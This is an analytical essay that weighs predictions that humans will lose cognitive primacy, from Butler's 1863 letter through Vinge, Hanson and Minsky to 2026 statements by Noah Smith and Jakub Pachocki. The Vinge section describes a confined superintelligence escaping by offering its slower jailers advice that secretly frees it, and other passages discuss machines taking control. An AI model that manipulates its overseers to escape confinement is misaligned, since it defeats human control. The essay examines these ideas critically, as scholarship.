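# Predictions that humans will lose their cognitive primacy: the arguments, their assumptions and their evidence

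## What is being predicted, and what would count as good grounds for it?

Cognitive primacy is humans' position as the most capable thinkers on Earth and, therefore, the main producers of knowledge and culture. Writers have predicted its loss since the 1860s. Most expect machines to take first place, though some expect humans altered by technology to take it. They disagree about whether that would be bad.

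The people who discuss these predictions come from several schools with overlapping vocabularies. Transhumanists believe that people can and should use technology to exceed the present limits of human bodies and minds. Critical posthumanists, who belong to a movement in the humanities, argue that humans were never the separate, central beings that humanism took them to be. The philosopher David Roden uses "speculative posthumanism" for his thesis that technically altered descendants of humans could cease to be human, though he does not claim that this would be good. AI researchers more often talk about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, take that definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and distinguish superintelligence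 from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. They add that much of the literature uses such terms interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a given author is predicting.

### Two statements from 2026

In February 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*. The text is more cautious than the title, saying that humans will stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet within the next couple of years and "arguably" already have. Smith points out that AI systems can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve open mathematical problems on their own and get top grades in graduate courses, and that most people can do none of this. Smith also cites a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which shows a steep rise in the length of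 the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need for them. Smith adds that spending on computing power is about to far exceed all that came before. To readers who doubt that machines really think, Smith replies that a submarine does not paddle its fins and still goes faster than any fish. The claim is therefore about performance, whatever goes on inside the machine, and where it rests on examinations, it compares AI with most people and not with the best.

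Smith then uses a pet rabbit to argue from intelligence to danger. The rabbit once bit Smith's finger by accident, and a tiger making the same mistake would have killed Smith. People have good reason to keep pets that are weaker than they are, and Smith concludes that from now on everyone will be sleeping next to a tiger. The subtitle describes humanity's destiny as "(mostly) out of our hands".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a longer statement in September, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that machine intelligence is "starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways", and credits the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil with foreseeing this moment. His claim is narrower than Smith's title. He thinks that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable, that present methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, and that AI needs to surpass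 people only in enough respects to become very useful or very dangerous. He predicts that if development continues along its present path, the next few years will probably bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own improvement.

Pachocki has two kinds of evidence for this. One is the long record of better results from larger computers, which OpenAI began to take seriously around 2017. The other is "internal results" that Pachocki does not describe and nobody outside the company can assess. According to a companion post from OpenAI, reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took the company's AI agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, though a good share needed none. People also still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy.

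Smith and Pachocki hold fairly similar views on ability, but they disagree about who will decide what happens next. Smith's subtitle treats that question as mostly settled. Pachocki treats it as open, and asks for slower development and international coordination so that humans keep control of the future, which would make little sense if they had already lost it.

### Four claims that need separating

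Texts that predict humans will lose their cognitive primacy tend not to distinguish between four predictions. The table lists each one, along with what someone who accepts the first would still have to believe to accept the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | What the ability claim needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ability claim | Machines or altered humans will outperform ordinary humans at most or all intellectual work | Nothing |
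| Culture claim | Humans will no longer make, select or pass on most of culture | People hand these activities to whoever does them best, and want the results |
| Power claim | Humans will no longer decide what happens to them | Greater ability turns into control, and people cannot or will not keep control by other means |
| Replacement claim, or succession | Other beings will take humanity's place altogether | The new beings have both the means and some reason to displace humans, or humans die out or change into something else |

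In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. Machines would do nearly all the work, and human labour would no longer earn most income. Humans would also lose much of their power, because fast machine minds would hold key positions of authority and push slow human committees and regulators to the margin. Yet Hanson thinks that some rich people might still pay real humans to entertain them, and that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone, for much the same reason that right-handed people do not plot against left-handed people. One can doubt that comparison, since the machines would think a thousand times faster than humans, and right-handed people have no such advantage. But Hanson's position is consistent, so replacement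 does not follow from machine ability, even when combined with a large loss of human power.

Smith's rabbit makes the same point by accident. It has very little say over its own life, and nothing has replaced it.

The culture claim could also be true while the ability claim is false, since systems that write cheaply enough could supply most of what people read without being cleverer than people. A text can easily move from one such claim to another without justifying the step. In a short paper, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane go from machines that outthink most humans, to the erosion of human judgement by algorithms, to a superintelligence that uses up the planet's resources with no regard for humanity. They also state that nobody has yet observed a system improving itself autonomously. Their account of present systems does not by itself give readers a reason to accept the claim about superintelligence.

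### Types of prediction and the methods behind them

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types. The first type, timelines and outcome predictions, names a milestone, usually with a date, such as a machine passing Alan Turing's conversation test by 2000. Scenarios are conditional, such as the claim that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Plans are predictions that a particular method will lead to AI, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. The last type, "issues and metastatements", covers obstacles and general claims about the field, including claims that AI is impossible.

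Smith offers a timeline. Pachocki's prediction is mostly a scenario, and it could be correct even if governments stopped the development and none of it happened.

The same authors list six methods that people use to make predictions. A causal model works from known mechanisms to a result, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a pattern whose causes nobody fully understands. Its great success is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The outside view puts a case in a class of supposedly similar cases and predicts from what happened to them. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictions mix several methods. Smith extends METR's curve, a non-causal model, and then takes an outside view by putting AI in the class of large animals that one should not keep at home, though nothing in the curve supports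 the choice of that class.

An economics writer counts as a non-expert on AI under this scheme. Armstrong and colleagues accept that non-experts can make good arguments, but they don't excuse a weak step, because a non-expert has no expertise to make up for it. They recommend judging such a prediction without knowing who made it. If that is impossible, a reader can imagine that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber and see whether their opinion of it changes.

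Experts' forecasts deserve some weight, but how much depends more on the task than on the person. Research on expert performance finds that judgement is good where the task repeats, the problem breaks into parts and the expert quickly learns whether the last answer was right. It is poor where the task is unique, experts disagree about what they are looking at and feedback comes late or never. Forecasting when AI will arrive has nearly all the features that make judgement poor. Armstrong and colleagues examined dated forecasts from a database assembled by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found them little better than random guesses. They advise experts to break the question into pieces, and to build a simple model and trust it over their own hunches. A scientist like Pachocki, who runs large training experiments, learns repeatedly whether more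 computing power has brought the expected gain. But no one has yet had any feedback on whether people can stay in charge of systems that improve themselves, so Pachocki's expertise lends much more weight to the forecast of AI's abilities than to any forecast about human control.

Much of the remaining work is finding assumptions that the predictor left unstated. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of the philosopher John Lucas, a sceptic who argued in 1961 that machines could never equal minds. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence that it cannot prove, and Lucas thought a human can see that the sentence is true. His argument works only if a program on a real computer is more like an ideal, logically all-knowing formal system than like a person, who is often inconsistent but still manages to function. Lucas may have been right to assume this.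 Stating the assumption lets the two sides debate it directly instead of talking past each other about the dignity of the mind.

The paper also distinguishes problems that yield to effort, which it calls grind, from problems that need insight. Project managers can often estimate grind fairly well, and Moore's law is the extreme case, in which the work of a great many engineers averages out to a smooth curve. Insights can't be scheduled. The paper uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unsolved when the paper appeared in 2014, where it is unclear how anyone could predict a solution date. If machines can search for new ideas, though, the distinction becomes less firm, because progress on some problems that used to depend on insight would then depend on computing power. Pachocki already treats AI research as largely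 grind, and describes new algorithms as discoveries made in the course of scaling.

### A worked case: Hanson's growth revolutions

Behind Hanson's picture of the robot economy stands a numerical forecast, and it shows what these tools can do to a serious attempt at extrapolation. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world economic output over two million years, 54 data points in all, and fitted a series of exponential curves to them. Each curve represents a way of living that grows at its own constant rate until a faster one overtakes it. Hanson put the earlier growth of animal brains in front as a stage for comparison. The version that Hanson preferred gives these values:

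| Growth mode | Time to double | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

(The real economy doubles about every fifteen years. In this version of the model that is because the change from farming to industry is still under way.)

Hanson bases the forecast on how much the economy's doubling time shrank at each earlier transition, which was about 150-fold from brain growth to hunting, 250-fold from hunting to farming and 145-fold from farming to industry. Dividing the current 6.3 years by each of these numbers gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date depends on how many times the industrial economy doubles before a faster kind of growth overtakes it. If it doubles as many times as hunting or farming did, the change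 should have come in 1976 or 1996. If it doubles as many times as brain growth did, the date is 2072. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson used rounder figures, with growth speeding up 60- to 250-fold and a transition that was either overdue or due around 2075. He gives the new doubling time there as a week to a month, though fifteen years divided by those factors comes to between three weeks and three months. Hanson argues that only machines able to replace human labour could cause such a jump, because every part of the economy is short of human time and attention, so his forecast about growth is also a forecast about intelligence.

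Hanson's own paper contains some of the best evidence on how far to trust this. A second version of the model, a plain sum of four exponentials, fits the past almost as well as the preferred version, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. It puts the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years, so the two versions' forecasts can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Hanson also checked what each version would have predicted from the data up to 1900. The plain sum gave 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the true figure of 37. The preferred version gave only 22, because it put the industrial transition forty years too late, and Hanson concluded that the model is less reliable on timing than on growth rates. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode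 within the next century.

Armstrong and colleagues also criticized the model with what they call a counterfactual resiliency check, which Armstrong's blog post *Non-causal models* explains at greater length. The check tests a model that derives a prediction from a past trend. It involves imagining a different history, consistent with everything else historians and scientists know, in which either the trend or the outcome changes while the other stays the same. If such histories are easy to come up with, the trend probably did not determine the outcome.

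It is easy to think of modest changes to history that would have broken Hanson's model. Climate could have kept people hunting for much longer. The ancient Greeks could have begun an industrial revolution, perhaps a slow one, or Europe could have lacked coal. Conversely, if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, and engineers might have had working emulations by the 1970s with the economic record unchanged. Moore's law holds up much better, since it is hard to think of a modest change that would have broken it. The absence of a free market might have, in which case the law depends on an assumption that nobody had stated.

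Readers of the post raised some good objections. One asked who decides whether an imagined history is plausible, because if the answer is the person doing the imagining, then the test only repeats that person's opinion. Another pointed out that after some two million years of hunting, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which makes its timing look much less accidental than the test supposes. (A third reader replied that the end of the last ice age would explain the coincidence. That makes climate decisive again.)

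Some of the imagined histories also fail as objections to Hanson's model, because its regularity is in the number of doublings, not in their dates. A climate that kept the hunting population from growing would delay every date without changing the number of doublings. A Greek industrial revolution around 300 BC would reduce the farming economy's doublings from 7.6 to about five, but at the present pace that shifts a forecast based on farming by only about forty years. The hibernating species does challenge the model, because it separates the difficulty of building thinking machines from the size of the economy, and the model doesn't represent that difficulty. The model also rests on three past transitions, while Moore's law had about 25 doublings behind it by one reader's count.

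The growth record does support a more modest conclusion. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the record could show either continuous acceleration or a sequence of separate modes. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective" that depends on neither reading. On this view, growth has sped up enormously before and nobody understands the mechanics well, so we should give some probability to its happening again. This conclusion doesn't specify a date or a doubling time, and it holds under any of the imagined histories.

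### From "if" to "then"

*If and Then*, by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), criticises a pattern of argument in the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, and the criticism applies to predictions of every type. Writers would begin a sentence with a mere possibility and end it with a consequence that demanded immediate attention. For example, it is legitimate to say that if it ever became possible to conquer ageing, people would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Participants in the debate dropped the condition and accused anyone who doubted the research of complicity in murder, although no one had brought the treatment any closer.

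Trend lines make it easier to treat a speculative prediction as well founded. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, about five letters, roughly four years later. The minutes included a forecast that at "a similar rate of progress" communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no trend led from spelling by concentration to the communication of thoughts. The forecast also depends almost entirely on what "similar" means, which the passage does not specify. If the devices gain the same number of bits a minute each year, they reach about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some twenty letters. If their speed keeps multiplying at the same rate, they reach over a million bits a minute.

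Nordmann notes that people approached global warming in a better order. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then asked what might stop it, and no one called for an ethics of life under water. Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann objects that this treats the lack of a disproof as a reason to take a possibility seriously, and that ethical attention is too scarce to give to possibilities on that basis.

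Improbable outcomes can still deserve study, because the importance of an outcome depends on its size as well as its likelihood. This is why people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, accepts much of Nordmann's diagnosis but defends a limited use of speculation, because far-fetched cases can clarify a principle or start a useful project, especially when authors are open about their assumptions. For writing regulations, Rueda prefers anticipatory ethics, which ties moral analysis to systematic foresight about what is plausible.

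The reply is sound, but it doesn't answer Nordmann's main point. Bostrom asked readers not to count on the absence of human-level AI by 2050, and with 24 years still to run, that was plainly good advice. But Nordmann's point was that a reason to study a possibility is not a reason to expect it, and it is still easy to find people confusing the two. Smith's essay first claims that humans have "arguably" lost first place and will "probably" lose their remaining skills too. By the last line Smith has dropped these qualifications and says that everyone will live with a tiger in the bedroom for the rest of their life. As of 2026, a great deal of evidence supports the "if" in the claim about ability. The claims about power and replacement depend on other "ifs", which evidence of ability does not establish.

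### Five tests

These criticisms amount to five questions to ask of any prediction about cognitive primacy, including a prediction that little will change.

1. Has the author stated the premises? Lucas left out the one on which everything turned. Smith's tiger needs the premise that a more intelligent thing endangers people in the way that a stronger animal does, and a critic can only examine that once it is in the open.
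2. Is there evidence for the premises apart from the conclusion and apart from the author's reputation? METR's measurements pass, since other people can check and dispute them. Pachocki's internal results may be excellent, but for an outsider they come down to trust in Pachocki.
3. Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes to the assumptions? Hanson's figure of about two weeks does not survive a switch to another curve that fits nearly as well.
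4. Is the conclusion no stronger than the premises allow? Sceptics fail here too. Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, which sounds like the end of superintelligence. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, it leaves room for a machine that beats every human in every situation that a human will ever meet.
5. Could anything refute the prediction, and has the author said what? "Machines will one day surpass us", with no date and no measure, is safe from all evidence. A forecast that a measured curve will keep rising for three more years is not.

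An argument is serious if it has explicit premises, evidence for them that doesn't depend on the conclusion, and some account of what would count against it. An argument that lacks any of these is speculative, though its conclusion may still be true. Even passing all five tests doesn't make a prediction true. Some of the most qualified people alive wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They divided the problem sensibly, pointed to earlier successes and expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, but it was far too optimistic. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, compared AI research to alchemy and was much more accurate about the following decades.

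## Where did the prediction come from?

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch, New Zealand newspaper The Press printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building their own successor.

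Butler argued by analogy with evolution. In his account, machines descend from simple ancestors, ultimately from the lever, and people select them for usefulness much as nature selects animals. The watch developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. The analogy gives a good reason to expect machines to keep improving at whatever people want from them, but a much weaker reason to expect them to become intelligent, since people choose watches for keeping time. Butler's only support for that step was his observation that engineers were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he said would be to them what intellect had been to humans. He set no date for the outcome, calling it "simply a question of time".

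Butler predicted that humans would lose power to machines but not be replaced by them. Humans would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better than before. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they depend on people to feed, repair and build them, much as people depend on livestock. He also saw that this reason for kindness would disappear if machines could ever reproduce unaided, and noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler adds that if readers think this impossible, their servitude has already begun, so he treats the most natural objection to his proposal as proof of his prediction.

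It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. According to the preface of *Erewhon*, he enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865, then rewrote it again as the machine chapters of the novel, an 1872 satire about a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. In those chapters, an Erewhonian author argues that present machines' lack of consciousness proves little about future ones, because a mollusc has hardly any consciousness either and humans evolved from even simpler things. Reviewers took the chapters as mockery of Darwin, which Butler denied.

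The novel also contains a reply, in which another Erewhonian author says that machines are extra limbs, so that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. Butler had tried out this second view in The Press shortly after the first letter, and he valued it enough to develop it into a biological theory of his own. If machines are limbs, people who add enough of them may turn into something else, whereas machines that are a rival species may overtake people.

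### Bernal's altered humans

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the Irish physicist J. D. Bernal argued that an ape that picked up a stone was already extending its body, and that clothes and spectacles extended it further. He thought the decisive step would be to put foreign parts inside the body. London's Daily Herald announced the book with the headline "NO MORE SEX!", according to *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015).

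Bernal imagined an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up his body or die. Surgeons keep his brain alive with a supply of fresh blood and attach its nerves to instruments and motors. Bernal said experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive this way. In later versions, the brain is housed in a rigid cylinder with artificial organs. Bernal reasoned that because nerve signals are electrical, brains could also be connected to each other by wire or radio. Connected brains would eventually form compound minds, which would outlive their members because new brains would replace old ones and the memories would be shared.

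Bernal called this account a fable, but it contains an argument. He claimed that a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food and do little for the mind. At some point, he argued, the human body and brain will limit further progress, and then "mechanical man" will have the advantage. Bernal anticipated the objection that responsive machines outside an unaltered body would serve just as well, but replied only that the limit must come "sooner or later". This reply is weak because the brain in his cylinder is an ordinary human brain. It would live longer and sense more, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to think better than a brain in a skull with good instruments until it joined other brains.

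Bernal was more careful about method than most of his successors. He warned that people's wishes distort their forecasts, most of all for the near future, and proposed to reason only from forces already at work, as the geologist Charles Lyell had done for the past. He thought one can predict where a single field is heading but not how fast, and that errors grow the further one looks because the fields affect each other. He therefore gave no dates. He thought there was "about an even chance" that something like his scheme would happen, but he did not derive this probability from anything.

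Bernal expected scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, to gain control of large funds and then of government, and finally to alter themselves so far that they became a separate species. Science's need for recruits from every class and scientists' loyalty to the rest of humanity stood in the way, but he thought both obstacles would weaken with time. The new species might reduce the numbers of the old one "in self-defense", or it might leave for space and keep the Earth as a zoo for humans who did not know they were in one. This resembles the domestication Butler predicted, but with altered humans as the keepers. Bernal expected ordinary people to keep their arts and religions even as they lost power.

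Meanwhile, stories about machines replacing humans outright were becoming familiar before anyone had built an electronic computer. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter on early twentieth-century popular culture and futurology, describes S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932). In Campbell's story, machines design and reproduce themselves, and eventually take humanity's place.

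### Turing and Anders

In 1951 Alan Turing, who had worked with computers, gave a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester titled *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He asked his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that intelligent machines were possible. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

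Turing argued that machines would surpass people in ability, but in this passage he does not explain how they would come to be in charge. He cites Butler instead, leaving out Butler's reasoning about mutual dependence and his expectation that the machines would be kind. In another BBC talk that year, quoted at length in *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), Turing treated ability and control separately. He said that people might keep the machines under control by switching off the power at the right moments, but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He added that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, a forecast so qualified and so long-range that it has little risk of being proved wrong.

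Gonçalves reads these remarks as satire with a serious point. On this reading, Turing was mocking intellectuals who feared for their jobs and authority, and he hoped that machines would turn them into ordinary people and spread power more widely. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, so the remarks are unlikely to have been a passing joke. This reading implies that Turing did believe machines could surpass people. It is much less clear whether he expected them to rule.

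Five years later the German philosopher Günther Anders published *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), roughly "The Obsolescence of Human Beings". His argument doesn't depend on machines that think. Anders held that people had begun to feel ashamed in front of their own products, because the products were carefully designed and their faulty parts could be replaced, while people were merely born. He called this Promethean shame. He also described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. A few people can build a bomb that kills a million, but nobody can picture a million deaths or feel proportionate responsibility for them. He thought radio and television made people passive consumers of a ready-made world.

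Anders therefore saw the loss as a present condition. He supported this claim by interpreting how people live, whereas Butler had used an analogy and Bernal a chain of future inventions. Failed forecasts about computers do not refute the claim, but it is hard to test, since Anders does not specify how much shame or passivity would have to disappear to prove him wrong. The gap between what people can make and what they can imagine also does not by itself stop them from making decisions. Governments have signed treaties limiting weapons whose effects no negotiator could fully imagine. The book still matters to the later debate because it shows that people could lose authority over their culture and their future to things without intelligence.

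### Dates and quantities in the 1990s

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He had been working on the idea for a decade. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine Omni as his first printed attempt at it.

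Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks and their users might together become so. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination was superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The last two routes belong to the tradition of extending human abilities, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from nothing.

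Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But he also wrote that the first three of the four depend largely on better computer hardware, so they are not independent, and a stall in hardware would set back all three. His main evidence was the steady improvement in hardware, for which he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec. Based on this trend, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

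Vinge's evidence allows a wider range of dates than the window he gave. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. He also thought that the software would be difficult, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. Together, these statements allow a date well after 2030. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

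Still, giving a window was an improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years to keep "within thirty years" from meaning a later date to each new reader. (The statistician I. J. Good, whose argument about self-improving machines Vinge quotes, thought in 1965 that such a machine would probably be built in the twentieth century.) Vinge also said that if the prediction failed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". Butler's letter includes no comparable description of failure. In 2007 Vinge gave a talk on the possibility that the singularity would not happen.

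Vinge also argued for the step that Turing had skipped, from greater ability to control. He thought bans would fail because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, so a country that bans it merely lets another get there first. He thought confinement would fail too, and compared the machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would find helpful advice to offer that also happened to set them free. This gives a mechanism by which ability could lead to control, though it assumes that the jailers act on advice they cannot check. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies" for what would follow. Nine of the thirty entries in his source list are works of fiction, two of them his own. He took the word "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who, as Vinge noted, seemed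 to mean ordinary technical progress.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 article for Scientific American, Marvin Minsky combined the idea that machines extend the human body with the idea that they will succeed humans. Minsky, who co-wrote the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, argued that medicine can replace hearts and joints and will eventually be able to replace each part of the brain, using machines that place individual atoms. People who do this, he reasoned, will have turned themselves into machines. He concluded that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

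In the article, Minsky cited experiments, reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, suggesting that people store no more than about two bits of lasting memory a second. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky also estimated that a million construction machines, each placing a thousand parts a second, could assemble a trillion parts in minutes. Because events in computer chips happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, he expected to design minds that think a million times faster than people.

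The arithmetic is right, but the speed of a machine's switches isn't enough to calculate how fast it would think. That also requires knowing how many operations a thought takes, and in 1994 nobody knew. Minsky himself said that the memory experiments resemble little that people do in real life, but he extended their limit to painting and skiing because he saw no reason why those should differ. None of these figures implies a date, and he gave only "the decades to come" as a timeframe.

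A different problem with his answer to the fear of replacement is that it relies on the word "children" to settle whether humans would have been replaced. He starts with a person who replaces worn parts of their own brain and arguably survives the process, and ends with "mind-children", a term he took from Moravec, whose makers would choose what they know and how many of them to build. Such beings might deserve affection, but their existence would not mean that anyone now alive had survived as one of them.

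### A movement of readers, and a forecast of war

Until the 1980s, people interested in these ideas had few places to discuss them. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022) traces the movement's name to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted humanity to "transcend itself", more through spiritual development than through machines. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, proposed freezing the dead until science could revive them. His book found a large publisher after Isaac Asimov approved of it, and it appeared in eleven languages, but hardly anyone volunteered to be frozen. The small group that formed around the idea included space enthusiasts, biologists and computer scientists.

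Transhumanists began to organise in California, where the British-born philosopher Max More moved in the late 1980s. He and Tom Morrow founded the journal Extropy, named as the opposite of entropy, and then the Extropy Institute. In 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, which, according to Farman, brought conferences and a Journal of Transhumanism. Speculative claims could now be reviewed by referees and read by people who remembered earlier ones. The journal's first volume included Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain.

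These readers did not all expect machines to overtake humans. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024) distinguishes transhumanists who expect AI to leave humanity far behind from those who regard AI as a tool and put their hopes in genetic engineering and drugs. Thomas also notes that transhumanists usually trace their movement to the Enlightenment, but the borrowing in the texts themselves goes back less far. Vinge took his hardware trend from a book by Moravec, and Minsky took his "mind-children" from the same book, so the two are not fully independent sources for the prediction.

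The network also passed on the predictions of Hugo de Garis, a researcher who was trying to build artificial brains. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, de Garis (1990) predicted brain-like computers within one to two human generations, and said that the resulting machines, called "artilects" (short for artificial intellects), would become the main issue in world politics. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to stop this, and a third camp would try to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. When Wired interviewed de Garis, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) summarised these views for the Extropians' mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* and compared them with Moravec's. Two years later another message on the list, *Artilects & stuff*, relayed de Garis's statement that a war killing billions was "almost inevitable" before 2100.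 The sender said that this was probably familiar to most members, and agreed with it, adding a winking face.

In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* de Garis argues that war would follow because Terrans would see the survival of the species at stake and kill to protect it, and Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. His estimate of the dead starts from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century. Those deaths show how many people a large war can kill, but they came from other disputes and don't show whether this war will happen. For it to happen, artilects must be feasible, the public must believe so in advance, the disagreement must produce armed camps, and the camps must fight before diplomacy or a finished machine settles the matter. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would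 be about 40%.

In the 1999 quotation, de Garis described the machines' abilities as "zillions" of times greater than those of humans. *The Artilect War*, a later conference paper by de Garis, changed this to "trillions of trillions". A ratio of that size can compare how many switching operations two devices perform per second, but nobody has a unit of intelligence that would allow the same comparison between machines and humans.

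De Garis and Vinge both expected superhuman machines, but disagreed about what people would do before the machines were built. Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt at a ban, while de Garis expected the opponents to be strong enough to fight a world war over a ban.

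## Do posthumanist philosophers predict anything?

Vinge subtitled his 1993 paper "How to survive in the post-human era", and the posthumans he had in mind were far more intelligent than any person. Many scholars in the humanities use the word differently. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, distinguishes the posthuman, a figure, from posthumanism, a way of thinking that comes after humanism, not after humans. Humanism, as Farman summarises it, is the view that reason and self-awareness set humans apart from the rest of nature and leave them free to make their own history. Someone can reject that view without predicting what will happen to humans.

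### After humanism

At the end of *The Order of Things* (1966), the French philosopher Michel Foucault wagered that man could be erased "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". By "man" he meant a figure in the organisation of knowledge, a being who both knows and is studied. Foucault thought this figure appeared in Europe only around the end of the eighteenth century, when economics, biology and the study of languages took their modern form. He wagered only that the figure would disappear if those arrangements of knowledge crumbled as earlier ones had.

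Foucault suspected that the change was near. His evidence was that linguistics, psychoanalysis and ethnology were explaining human life through structures people are unaware of, and could do without a concept of man. But he also wrote that his remarks were "not affirmations", only questions that nobody could yet answer. So he made something close to a forecast about academic disciplines. Balibar (2015), in *'Quasi-Transcendentals'*, points out that Foucault's choice of disciplines can look arbitrary, since he gave biology and economics a central place and never really considered sociology or psychology. Balibar also reports a widespread view that structuralism, the movement associated with the book, has nothing more to offer. That counts against Foucault's suspicion, because he took the rise of structural linguistics as one of his main signs.

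The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles thinks the change has already happened. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) opens with Turing's test, in which someone at a terminal exchanges messages with two unseen parties and has to tell the human from the machine. Hayles argues that whatever the player guesses, "you have already become posthuman", because the player's perception and will already run through a system that includes machines. She rejects the idea that a mind is a pattern of information that could leave its body unharmed, as in Moravec's proposal to download consciousness into a computer, and argues that thought depends on the body that does the thinking. If she is right, an upload might not preserve the person, but that doesn't rule out machines outperforming people. In the review *N. Katherine Hayles' Posthumanism*, Davis (1999) describes her as open to a future full of increasingly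 intelligent machines.

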